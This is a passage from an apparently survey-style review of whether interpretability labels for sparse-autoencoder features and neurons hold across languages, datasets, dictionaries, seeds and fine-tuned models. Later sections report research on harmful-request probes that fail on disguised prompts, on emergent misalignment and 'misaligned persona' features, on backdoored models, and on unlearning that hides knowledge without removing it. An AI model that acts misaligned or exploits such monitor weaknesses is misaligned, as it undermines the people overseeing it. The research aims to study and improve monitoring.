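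Méloux and colleagues consider outperforming a random network a weak test, because several incompatible explanations can pass it. For example, a control cannot establish whether a feature should be labelled "plural" or "ends in 's'". It does show whether the observed agreement could have failed. Agreement that would have held for any network, direction or label is not evidence about the one being tested.

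## Whether labels hold for new languages, domains and wordings

A feature labelled "plural nouns" could pass every test in English and still be inactive on the Spanish phrase "los perros". Confirming the link between a label and a feature's behaviour on one range of inputs does not guarantee that the link holds outside that range, so applying the label to Spanish requires evidence from Spanish text.

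People routinely apply labels to texts on which the feature was never tested. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a formal condition under which this is safe. If a learned rule and the right answer each depend on only a few properties of the input, the rule will do about as well on any new texts in which those properties occur in the same combinations about as often, however different the texts are otherwise. For example, if a feature labelled "plural nouns" responds to words that end in "s", its error rate depends on how many plurals don't end in "s" and how many other words do. Those proportions are probably similar in English news reports and travel guides, but they are different in German, where few plurals end in "s". Applying the condition requires knowing which properties the feature responds to, which is what people wanted to learn from the label.

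A label can fail on new inputs for two reasons. The feature may track the property only in some settings, as when it responds to plurality in English but not in Spanish. The label should then be limited to those settings. Alternatively, the label may have described only part of what the feature tracks. For example, a feature labelled "plural" may respond to any word that ends in "s", in which case it needs a different label. If the feature is inactive on "children", either explanation is possible, but if it is active on "bus", the second is more likely.

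### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a neuron's label can depend on the texts used to choose it. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, kept one activation vector per sentence from the last layer, and read the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. Three of the collections, taken alone, would each have suggested a different, clear label for neuron 221. Among questions from Quora, it was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it was most active on sentences that began with a date, and in novels, on sentences in which a character pulled something out of a pocket or a bag.

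Like neuron 221, other neurons showed different patterns in different collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four. Two annotators, who did not know which sets were random, both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Random directions in the activation space gave patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear theme among the top sentences for a direction is weak evidence that the network uses that direction.

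The illusion arises mostly from the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left them out.

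Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five levels and checked whether a word's frequency rose at every step or fell at every step. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word. Five levels in random order have a 1 in 60 chance (2/5!) of forming such a pattern, so it would appear by chance in four independent collections for about one pair in 13 million. BERT therefore has directions with a stable relation to certain words, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find them.

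The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a later study of neurons, drew its examples from a large mixed collection and checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of that collection. It notes that a neuron might still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text. Mixed collections are also biased, since most of their text is usually English.

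### The same Serbian sentence in two alphabets

To find out whether a feature follows meaning, researchers need to change a text while keeping its meaning fixed. Serbian is better suited to this than translation, which changes the words, the grammar and often the meaning slightly. Serbian speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. The converted sentence has the same words in the same order, but a language model receives different tokens. Both versions are also ordinary written Serbian, whereas a model would rarely have seen Russian in Latin letters, for example.

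*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Karne paired each sentence with a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected, and with an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne then ran them all through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. The overlap between two texts is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one.

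| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English sentence and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language (English sentence and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Alphabet, language and meaning (English sentence and unrelated Russian one) | 0.13 |

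A text activated about 22 features in one of the middle layers, so an overlap of 0.39 between two texts means that they share about 12 features, and 0.13 means about 5. The overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57, or about 16 shared features, in the lower-middle layers. Many features evidently respond to something that stays the same when the language, alphabet and wording all change. In an earlier, smaller study of 30 sentences, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), Karne found that the overlap between the two Serbian versions grew with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell.

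High overlap between sets of features doesn't show that any single label holds, so Karne tested labels separately. The test used features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia label described a topic or meaning rather than a spelling or a language. If such a feature follows its topic, it should also be active on the Serbian versions, and each case where it isn't counts as a miss.

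| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53 the features missed 30.1% of the Serbian sentences on average, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. They missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, although the rates for the two alphabets were almost equal at layer 16. Each layer has its own dictionary, so the trend compares different features and doesn't show that any one of them got worse. On unrelated Serbian sentences in Cyrillic, the features at layer 53 were inactive 96% of the time, so they still carried a lot of information about the topic in Serbian.

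The fourfold gap is probably an overestimate. Karne selected features that were active on the English original, and the English paraphrase closely resembles that text, so the selection partly explains the low miss rate on paraphrases. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used to select features. The gap between languages was wider, however, in a smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, where features in the last layer tested missed 54% of Serbian sentences and 6% of English paraphrases.

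Karne's results also give a rough idea of how often features of this kind are exceptions to the law that a model treats a sentence and its translation alike. In the largest model, the law failed in a fifth to a third of cases for Serbian, even though the same features had already carried over from English to Russian.

### Whether the label, the feature or the tokens are at fault

Gemma's tokenizer breaks Serbian into smaller pieces than English, with 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic, 2.0 in Latin letters and 1.2 in English. Sentences with a larger difference in token count between their Cyrillic and Latin versions had less overlap in active features, but this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap, so token counts are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between the alphabets. However, Karne ran this check on the overlap of all active features, not on the misses,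 and token counts don't show whether the model has seen a given token often enough to learn it well.

The labels are a more likely explanation for the misses. Karne inspected 60 of the misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's top examples, but that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature, labelled "airport", stopped tracking its concept when it missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence that mentions Timbuktu's airport. Another, labelled "emergency preparedness", was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Its label evidently describes only part of what the feature responds to.

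In cases of the second kind, the label is correct for the Serbian sentence counted as a miss, since the concept is absent and the feature is inactive. The label fails on the English and Russian versions, where the feature is active although the concept is absent. A miss rate of 30% therefore does not mean that the labels were wrong about 30% of the Serbian sentences. Karne inspected a small number of misses alone and could see which alphabet each came from, so the 58% could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

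The gap between the alphabets must come from the features rather than their labels. The ratio at layer 53 was 1.35 with labels written by one language model and 1.36 with labels written by another. Including features whose labels describe spelling or a particular language barely changed it. If a feature is active on one version of a sentence and inactive on the other, relabelling it cannot remove that difference, although a label such as "airports, less reliably in Serbian Cyrillic" could describe it.

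Karne suspects that features work best on the forms of text that were most common in training. English makes up 40–45% of pages in a large public crawl of the web, Russian 6–7% and Serbian about 0.2%. By one estimate, about 70% of Serbian web text is in Latin letters. The miss rate rises as the form of text gets rarer, which suggests Karne may be right, but the comparison covers only four forms of text, and the crawl may differ from Gemma's training data. A more general feature may instead take over when the model is less sure of the content, and the information would then still be in the network under a different label. Karne also recorded only the last token of each sentence. A feature that was active on the Serbian word for "airport" but inactive by the end of the sentence would count as a miss, so some of the misses may be cases where the feature was active earlier in the sentence.

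### Answerable questions in five datasets

A labelled property stays fairly well defined when the language changes, but a change of subject can make it unclear what the property is. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied one such property, whether a question can be answered from the information at hand, using five datasets. Two had passages that either contained the answer or did not, and a third had yes-or-no questions about a passage. The fourth had equations that either gave a value for every variable or did not, such as n / v with both numbers given. In the fifth, the model had to say whether it knew the age of a famous or invented actor.

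The researchers searched a Gemma 2 dictionary of about 131,000 entries for single features that could sort 2,000 questions from the first dataset, and compared them with a probe that read the raw activations. On new questions from the same dataset, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probe about 90%. Both were erratic on other datasets. Several features and the probe did well on equations. Some of the features did reasonably well on actors, where the probe did badly, and the features did badly on yes-or-no questions. When the researchers trained the probe on a different sample of the same questions, it remained accurate on the original dataset, but its results on the others changed a lot. High accuracy on the original dataset therefore gave little indication of which probe would transfer.

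Every dataset had a feature that could sort its questions with more than 80% accuracy, but these were different features, and the search on the first dataset did not find them. Combining up to five features did no better than the best single feature on unfamiliar data. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search can fail even when good features exist.

Their results could also mean that "answerable" covers several properties. Looking up a fact in a passage, checking that a variable has a value and recognising an actor's name can all be described the same way in English, but there is no obvious reason for a network to have a single feature for all three. If so, a feature that responds to missing facts in passages would need a narrower label, and its failure on actors would not be a defect in the feature. By contrast, five rewordings of the instructions around the passage made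 little difference to either method.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Harmful intent matters more to people who monitor models, and a detector for it has to work on requests that nobody anticipated. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected SAE features to have an advantage over raw activations here, because a classifier limited to a few features should have to rely on the important ones. A probe on raw activations can use thousands of numbers, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts.

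They trained both kinds of classifier on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The new prompts included unfamiliar ways of disguising a harmful request, and harmless tasks that contained alarming text. Each classifier's score was the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The raw probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature fit even the training prompts well. A classifier with about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

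Part of the cause is that the SAE loses information. Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and compared it with the probe on the original activations. The probe on the reconstruction scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar data alone would have missed almost all of the loss.

The SAE features did help with checking the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to be a question-mark feature, which worked because only the harmless prompts included questions. Someone who labelled it from these data alone might have called it "harmless request". The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which probably helped the raw probe too.

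Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment does not test whether SAEs find the right concepts, because even a perfect dictionary might not make a classifier transfer better. Better transfer depends on whether relying on a few concepts is a good strategy for the task. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that such a large gap still suggests a failure to find the right concept, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs are poor. Another reader suggested that the feature might track a slightly different category that matches the researchers' idea of harmful intent in most cases. Testing such a feature would mean checking whether it predicts what the model does, such as refusing, rather than whether it matches the labels in a dataset.

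This last suggestion matters most for feature labels. If the model refuses according to its own category, a feature for that category that is labelled "harmful intent" could have an excellent output link and a poor input link. The DeepMind experiment measured only the input link. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a similar study across many datasets, also found that SAE features did not consistently improve on simpler methods. The interpretability company Goodfire objects that most such comparisons use clean data that differ little from the training data, which could hide the features' advantages. This objection is reasonable for many tests, but it applies poorly to the DeepMind experiment, which deliberately used new sources and new disguises.

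### Why probes fail on unfamiliar inputs

A raw probe's near-perfect transfer is unusual. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 29 public datasets. The main probe scored 0.998 on the same measure when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but the scores of five probe designs fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 when the researchers held out a whole dataset. Ordinary typing errors also made probes less reliable, even though the errors rarely changed the user's request.

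Researchers usually name a probe after the property it was meant to find, so the name can be as misleading as a feature's label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early probes meant to detect true statements failed on negated ones. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same high score, it might be tracking how well "Paris" and "France" go together. The name "truth" would then fit the probe only on statements without "not".

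A drop in accuracy can also come from the new data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a probe whose estimates explained 64% of the variation in a quantity on familiar data and 40% on new data. The network's representation might have become worse, or the new data might have contained less information about the quantity. For a "plural nouns" feature, sentences such as "The sheep slept" would have this effect, because nobody can tell whether "sheep" is singular or plural. Researchers should therefore estimate how well the best possible judge could do on the new texts before they attribute the drop to the feature.

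Another useful check is to train a fresh probe on the new data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one task did badly on others, but probes trained on each task separately did well, so the network still encoded the information, but differently for each task. Similarly, if a "plural nouns" feature fails in Spanish but a fresh probe for Spanish plurals succeeds, the network still represents plurality, but it has to be read from somewhere other than that feature.

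New combinations of familiar properties can also cause failures. Suppose a network marks plurals with the direction (1, 0) and the past tense with (−0.6, 0.8), and a feature detects plurals by checking whether the first number is above 0.5. That number is 1 for a plural in the present tense and −0.6 for a singular in the past tense, so the feature gets both right. For a plural in the past tense, the number is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the feature is wrongly inactive. Different weights would fix this example, but *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, there may be no fixed set of weights that works for every combination. Testing each property by itself will not reveal such a failure.

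### Different surroundings for the same request

Users also put the same request in different surroundings, such as after an irrelevant sentence or inside a template. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how this affects features in 27 dictionaries for eight language models. They changed each of 1,000 prompts in several ways and compared every feature's activation at the same point in the request. They then selected the features whose activation changed a lot and consistently in the same direction.

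In all 27 dictionaries, changes to the context or template moved these features more than small edits to punctuation or wording did. The shifts were also fairly predictable. On new variations of the same kinds, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features chosen at random from those with large changes.

These shifts affected classifiers that use the features. For two models, Mei and Ma trained a linear safety classifier on SAE features and then fixed its weights, so a feature's contribution to a change in the score was exactly its weight times its change in activation. In Gemma 3 4B, the features that shifted consistently contributed 0.240 on average, compared with 0.022 for other features with similar weights. A feature can therefore have a large effect on the score for unfamiliar prompts because its activation changes a lot, even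 if its weight is not unusual.

Mei and Ma's results need not conflict with the finding that reworded instructions did not hurt the detection of answerable questions, because Heindrich and colleagues counted correct answers, while Mei and Ma measured activations. A fall in activation from 3.2 to 2.4 is a large shift, but with a threshold of 1 the feature stays active and its label still holds. A label should even predict some shifts. For example, a feature labelled "numbered lists" should become active when someone puts a request into a numbered list. Mei and Ma's results are best taken as a guide to where labels need testing, with more attention to changes in surrounding text than to changes in punctuation.

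### A label that includes its tested range

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, criticises the common practice of reporting results on selected examples or on samples from a narrow range of texts. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests also requiring confirmed claims to pass tests on unfamiliar inputs. That would help, but "unfamiliar" is too broad to be a pass criterion. Karne's features, for example, transferred from English to Russian but did worse in Serbian. A label should list the kinds of input it has been tested on, with a result for each.

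A position paper, *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026), proposes something similar for explanations in general, called "mechanism cards". A card states the explanation's assumptions about the mechanism and the measurements, and a further statement lists the alternatives that the evidence does not rule out. A card for a "plural nouns" feature could be quite short. The numbers here are made up.

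| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Reading | Activation above 1 on the noun's last token; threshold fixed before testing |
| English news | Active on 282 of 300 plural nouns and 9 of 300 singular ones |
| The same sentences inside a template | Active on 270 of 300 and 12 of 300 |
| Spanish news | Active on 120 of 300 and 6 of 300 |
| Alternatives still open | "Plural nouns and pronouns" |
| Not tested | Other languages, computer code, misspelled nouns |

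Separate results for each language show that the feature finds 94% of plurals in English but 40% in Spanish, a difference that the bare label or an average over the two languages would hide. Giving counts as well as percentages lets readers judge how much a result can support. If a feature is active on all of n randomly chosen plural nouns, its true miss rate is probably below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one miss more than 95% of the time. With 300 nouns, the limit is about 1%. The limit applies only to nouns drawn in the same way from the same kind of text, so testing more English nouns doesn't lower it for Spanish.

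Nobody can test 16,384 features on every kind of text, so the intended use should determine which tests come first. Someone who wants to monitor a "harmful request" feature needs results for the languages and disguised wordings that real users choose. A first check takes little compute, because a single run of the model on a set of translated sentences gives the activations of every feature in a dictionary. Karne suggests flagging features that are active on one version of a sentence and inactive on another, and including several languages among the examples given to the explainer. Flagging requires no judge or label and shows that a feature is inconsistent, but someone still has to read the sentences to find out whether the labelled property was there.

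## Whether labels hold across dictionaries, layers and retrained models

When researchers test a label on new texts, the model and its dictionary stay the same, so the label still refers to the same feature. If feature 108 is labelled "plural nouns" and someone trains a second dictionary on the same model, feature 108 in the new dictionary will probably be about something else. The label can carry over only if the new dictionary has a corresponding feature and researchers can find it. The same problem arises with another layer, another model or a retrained version of the same model.

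### Three ways to match features

The order of a dictionary's entries is arbitrary, because shuffling them doesn't change what the SAE computes. Researchers therefore match features by their properties.

The method that takes the least compute is to compare the directions of two features. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so they point in almost the same direction. The comparison requires no text, but it makes sense only if both dictionaries describe the same activation space, as two dictionaries for one layer do.

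Comparing activations works even for unrelated models. *Towards Universality* (2024) used this method on Pythia and Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. The researchers ran both models on 1 million tokens and recorded the activations of 24,576 features per layer. For each Pythia feature i, they looked for the Mamba feature j whose activations correlated with it most strongly:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(a_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, a_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

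The result of matching features between two models depends on which model's features are matched to the other's. Pythia features for plural people and plural objects could both have the same "plural nouns" feature in Mamba as their best match, but that feature can have only one best match in Pythia.

Researchers can also compare features by ablating each one and checking whether the output changes in the same way. This takes more work, but it can distinguish features that look alike under the other methods. Goel and colleagues' two "green" features had similar top texts and promoted similar tokens, yet only one affected the answer about grass.

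A label can describe the texts that activate a feature or the feature's effect on the model's output, and the right way to test whether the label also fits another feature depends on which it describes. If it describes the texts, correlated activations are evidence that it fits both features. If it describes the effect, the evidence is that both features change the output in similar ways. Two features with the same dictionary direction add the same thing to the network's state, but they may be active on different texts.

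### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and gave every SAE the same data in the same order. For one part of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features in one run also appeared in another. They counted matches in three steps:

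1. Pair every entry in one dictionary with a different entry in the other, so that the average cosine between their encoder weights is as high as possible.
2. Make a second set of pairs in the same way from the dictionary weights.
3. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7.

The encoder determines when a feature is active and the dictionary weights determine what it adds, so this rule roughly requires both parts of the feature to recur.

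Pairing features one to one made little difference, because taking each feature's nearest neighbour gave almost the same share. The threshold matters more. In a smaller test on Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared. Features with the same partner both times had an average cosine of 0.72, so many probably fell just short of 0.7. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that having the same partner twice doesn't make two features similar, since the best available partner may still be a poor match.

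A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much closer than chance would produce in a high-dimensional space. With 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.17 with it. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares every similarity score with a random baseline of this kind, because an SAE's reconstruction can seem to have stopped improving while its directions match those from another run barely better than chance.

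Two other studies required only the dictionary directions to match, and both found more agreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained three SAEs per setting on Pythia-70m (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

| Model and dictionary size | What has to match | Features with a match |
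|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 entries | Encoder and dictionary weights | 30% in one other run |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768 entries | Encoder and dictionary weights | 42% in one other run |
| GPT-2, 16,384 entries | Dictionary weights only | About 75% in an average other run |
| Pythia-70m, 8,192 entries | Dictionary weights only | 64% in both of two other runs |

These rows differ in more than the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, doubling the number of active features from 64 to 128 lowered the share from 64% to 56%. With 256 active features, the share was 3%, though most entries in that dictionary were almost never active.

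Feature stability also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs. With a TopK SAE that kept 64 features active, 52% were stable. With the older design, which penalises the sum of activations, 81% were stable at a similar number of active features, but the reconstruction explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89%). When both designs explained about 86% of the variance, the older one still had more stable features (76%, compared with 62%), but it used almost three times as many active features.

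All three of these studies gave every run the same data in the same order, which probably raised the agreement. Agreement can be much lower when the amount of data differs. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million activation vectors. A dictionary trained on 5 million vectors reconstructed the activations nearly as well but shared only 2% of its features with the 500-million-vector dictionary, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. Scores for automatic labels did not rise steadily with more data, so a good label score doesn't show that another run would find the same feature. The subject of the texts also matters. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared dictionaries for papers on machine learning and on astrophysics and found that only a small subset of features matched well.

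### Which features come back

Some features must be much more reproducible than others. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs and found that about 35% of features had no match in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had the average 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have no match.

On GPT-2, most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. About 10% were unstable, meaning they had a match in at most 5% of the other runs. Longer training lowered this share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

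Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features, because those were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). The labels for the two groups differed too. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. GPT-5 was 88% accurate at telling from the label alone whether a feature was stable.

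An unstable feature can still have an accurate label. One of Paulo and Belrose's features is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a detection test. Its closest partner in the other run had a cosine of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. By contrast, a feature for adverbs of frequency such as "often" had a partner with a cosine of 0.97 and almost the same label. Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs as illustrations, but the first is enough to show that an accurate label for a feature in one dictionary can fail to describe any single feature in another.

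Two training runs may represent the same information even when their features don't match. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so no pair of directions matches at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets can reproduce the vector (1, 1, 1) exactly, with activations of 1, 1 and 1 in the first run and about 1.67, 0.33 and 0.33 in the second.

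Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that features in real dictionaries can be unstable because they share dimensions. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and largely the same dimensions in every run. They then built artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring. This shows that sharing dimensions is enough to make features unstable, though there may be other causes in real models. Where shared dimensions are the cause, a label for the whole group of features could carry over between runs even if labels for individual features can't.

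Features that match across runs also seem to respond to much the same inputs. Lim and colleagues checked whether features with matching directions were active on the same tokens, and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Features in crowded parts of the dictionary, with many similar directions nearby, recurred more often than isolated ones, and their matches agreed even more closely. This surprised the researchers, who had expected crowding to make directions vary more between runs.

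Crowding and five other measurements from a single run predicted stability fairly well. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. A laboratory could therefore estimate, without doing more runs, which of its labels are likely to carry over.

### Larger dictionaries and labels with new exceptions

Dictionary size changes features even when the seed stays the same. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described the number of features as a "knob" that sets the resolution at which people see the model. In a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several. A "plural nouns" feature, for example, might become separate features for people, animals and objects. The original label would be too broad for any of these, but someone who read the new features' top examples would notice.

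Absorption is harder to notice. The general feature remains in the large dictionary, but it stops activating on some cases that now have their own entries. In Paulo and Belrose's example, a feature for words that start with "L" may stop activating on "lion" once the dictionary also has an entry for "lion", which makes that word an exception to the general feature's label.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one property implies another. Suppose a network adds the vector (1, 0) for any plural and (0, 1) for the word "children". Since "children" is plural, it produces (1, 1). The table shows three dictionaries that reproduce this vector exactly.

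| | Activation of "plural nouns" | Direction of the "children" entry | Its activation | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Partial absorption | 0.5 | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| Full absorption | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training favours the lowest sum, so the "children" entry takes over the plural direction. This does not increase the loss on other texts, because the entry is never active on a singular noun.

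Suppose a small dictionary's feature is active on all of 1,000 plural nouns in some test texts, and 120 of these are "children", "men" or "women". If a larger dictionary for the same unchanged network has separate entries that absorb those three words, the general feature's sensitivity to plural nouns drops from 100% to 88%. Its label should now be "plural nouns other than 'children', 'men' and 'women'", but its top examples would still suggest "plural nouns". Its effect on the output also changes, because ablating it would no longer make "are" less likely after "The children", while ablating the "children" entry would.

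Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more activations didn't consistently reduce absorption. Absorption probably isn't the main reason that runs with different seeds learn different features, because longer training increases absorption but also makes the runs' features more similar. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of absorption in their SAEs, though they caution that the standard test may not suit the part of the network they studied.

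### Neighbouring layers and different models

Each layer adds to the network's state, so neighbouring layers have much in common. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 using only the SAEs' weights. The matching worked best at a moderate level of sparsity and became harder when more than about 100 features were active. But the Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every dictionary in the collection these SAEs came from. SAEs that start from the same weights may end up with similar entries, so the result probably overstates how well features match between layers. Shone and Dunlap found, without relying on a dictionary, that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the shared seed doesn't affect their result.

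A feature's direction in one model doesn't help researchers find the matching feature in a separately trained model, even if the models do the same thing. According to *Features of SAEs are universal*, two transformers with the same design and training but different starting weights compute the same function, yet their activation spaces differ by what looks like a random rotation. If one model represents plurals with the direction (1, 0), the other might use (0.6, −0.8). An SAE trained on one of these models failed badly on the other. A label such as "plural nouns" could still be right for a feature in each model, but researchers would have to find the second feature by its activations or effects.

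Another solution is to translate the models' activations into a common space. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) did this for four language models and trained one dictionary of 32,768 features for all of them, with 32 active at a time. When two models read the same text, the overlap between their active features was about 0.6, so they shared about 24 of the 32. The overlap was just as high for a fifth model, OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary. The two features the study shows in detail, for cardinal numbers and for nationalities, responded to the same kinds of word in every model shown.

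This is promising for labels, since an entry number now means the same thing in several models. However, two examples are little evidence about the other 32,766 entries, and some of the agreement may come from the translation step, which is meant to make the models comparable. It would help to know how often a label written for one model passes a detection test on the others.

### Fine-tuned models

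Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for example to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. The new model starts from the old one's weights, so the old model's dictionary may still fit it.

Studies of emergent misalignment rely on this. Emergent misalignment is when fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model respond maliciously to unrelated prompts. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* describes the method for Llama and Qwen models:

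1. Train an SAE on the original model.
2. Fine-tune the model on bad medical advice.
3. Run both models on the same prompts and subtract their average activations.
4. Find the dictionary directions that best describe the difference.

The features that became more active included ones for villains and for gaslighting. The work follows *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which OpenAI also tested how features affect a model's output. Steering a model towards one "misaligned persona" direction increased misalignment, and steering away from it reduced misalignment. At least some labels can therefore still hold after a change in training that dramatically alters the model's behaviour.

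This method is better at finding old features than new ones, though. If fine-tuning created a new feature, the original dictionary would have no entry for it, and the change would appear as a mixture of existing features. A crosscoder is meant to avoid this by learning one dictionary for both models. Each entry has a single activation but two directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) places each entry on a scale according to the lengths of these directions. Entries near 0 count as "base-only", those near 1 as "chat-only", and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

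The name "chat-only" was unreliable. The usual sparsity penalty can shrink a base direction to zero even if the base model represents the same property, and most of the supposedly chat-only entries had problems of this kind. Someone who relied on the name would overestimate how much fine-tuning had changed the model.

Neurons are easier to follow because they keep their positions during fine-tuning and so need no matching. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version. Their models had deliberately been given hidden flaws, including emergent misalignment and backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a certain trigger). They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If so, a label written for the base model is a good first guess for the fine-tuned one. Such narrow training may not be typical, however,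 and the longer training that produces a chat assistant could change neurons more.

Shone and Dunlap also studied unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead. This matters for output links because a neuron could still contribute the same fact while another part of the network keeps it out of the answer. The neuron's label would then seem false in a test of the model's answers, even though the neuron had hardly changed.

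### Labels for one dictionary or for a stable core

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but shouldn't be read as a complete list of the features a model really uses. On this view, a label applies only to one model and one dictionary. Absorption strongly supports this, because a label that fits a feature in one dictionary can be false of the corresponding feature in a larger one, even when the model is the same.

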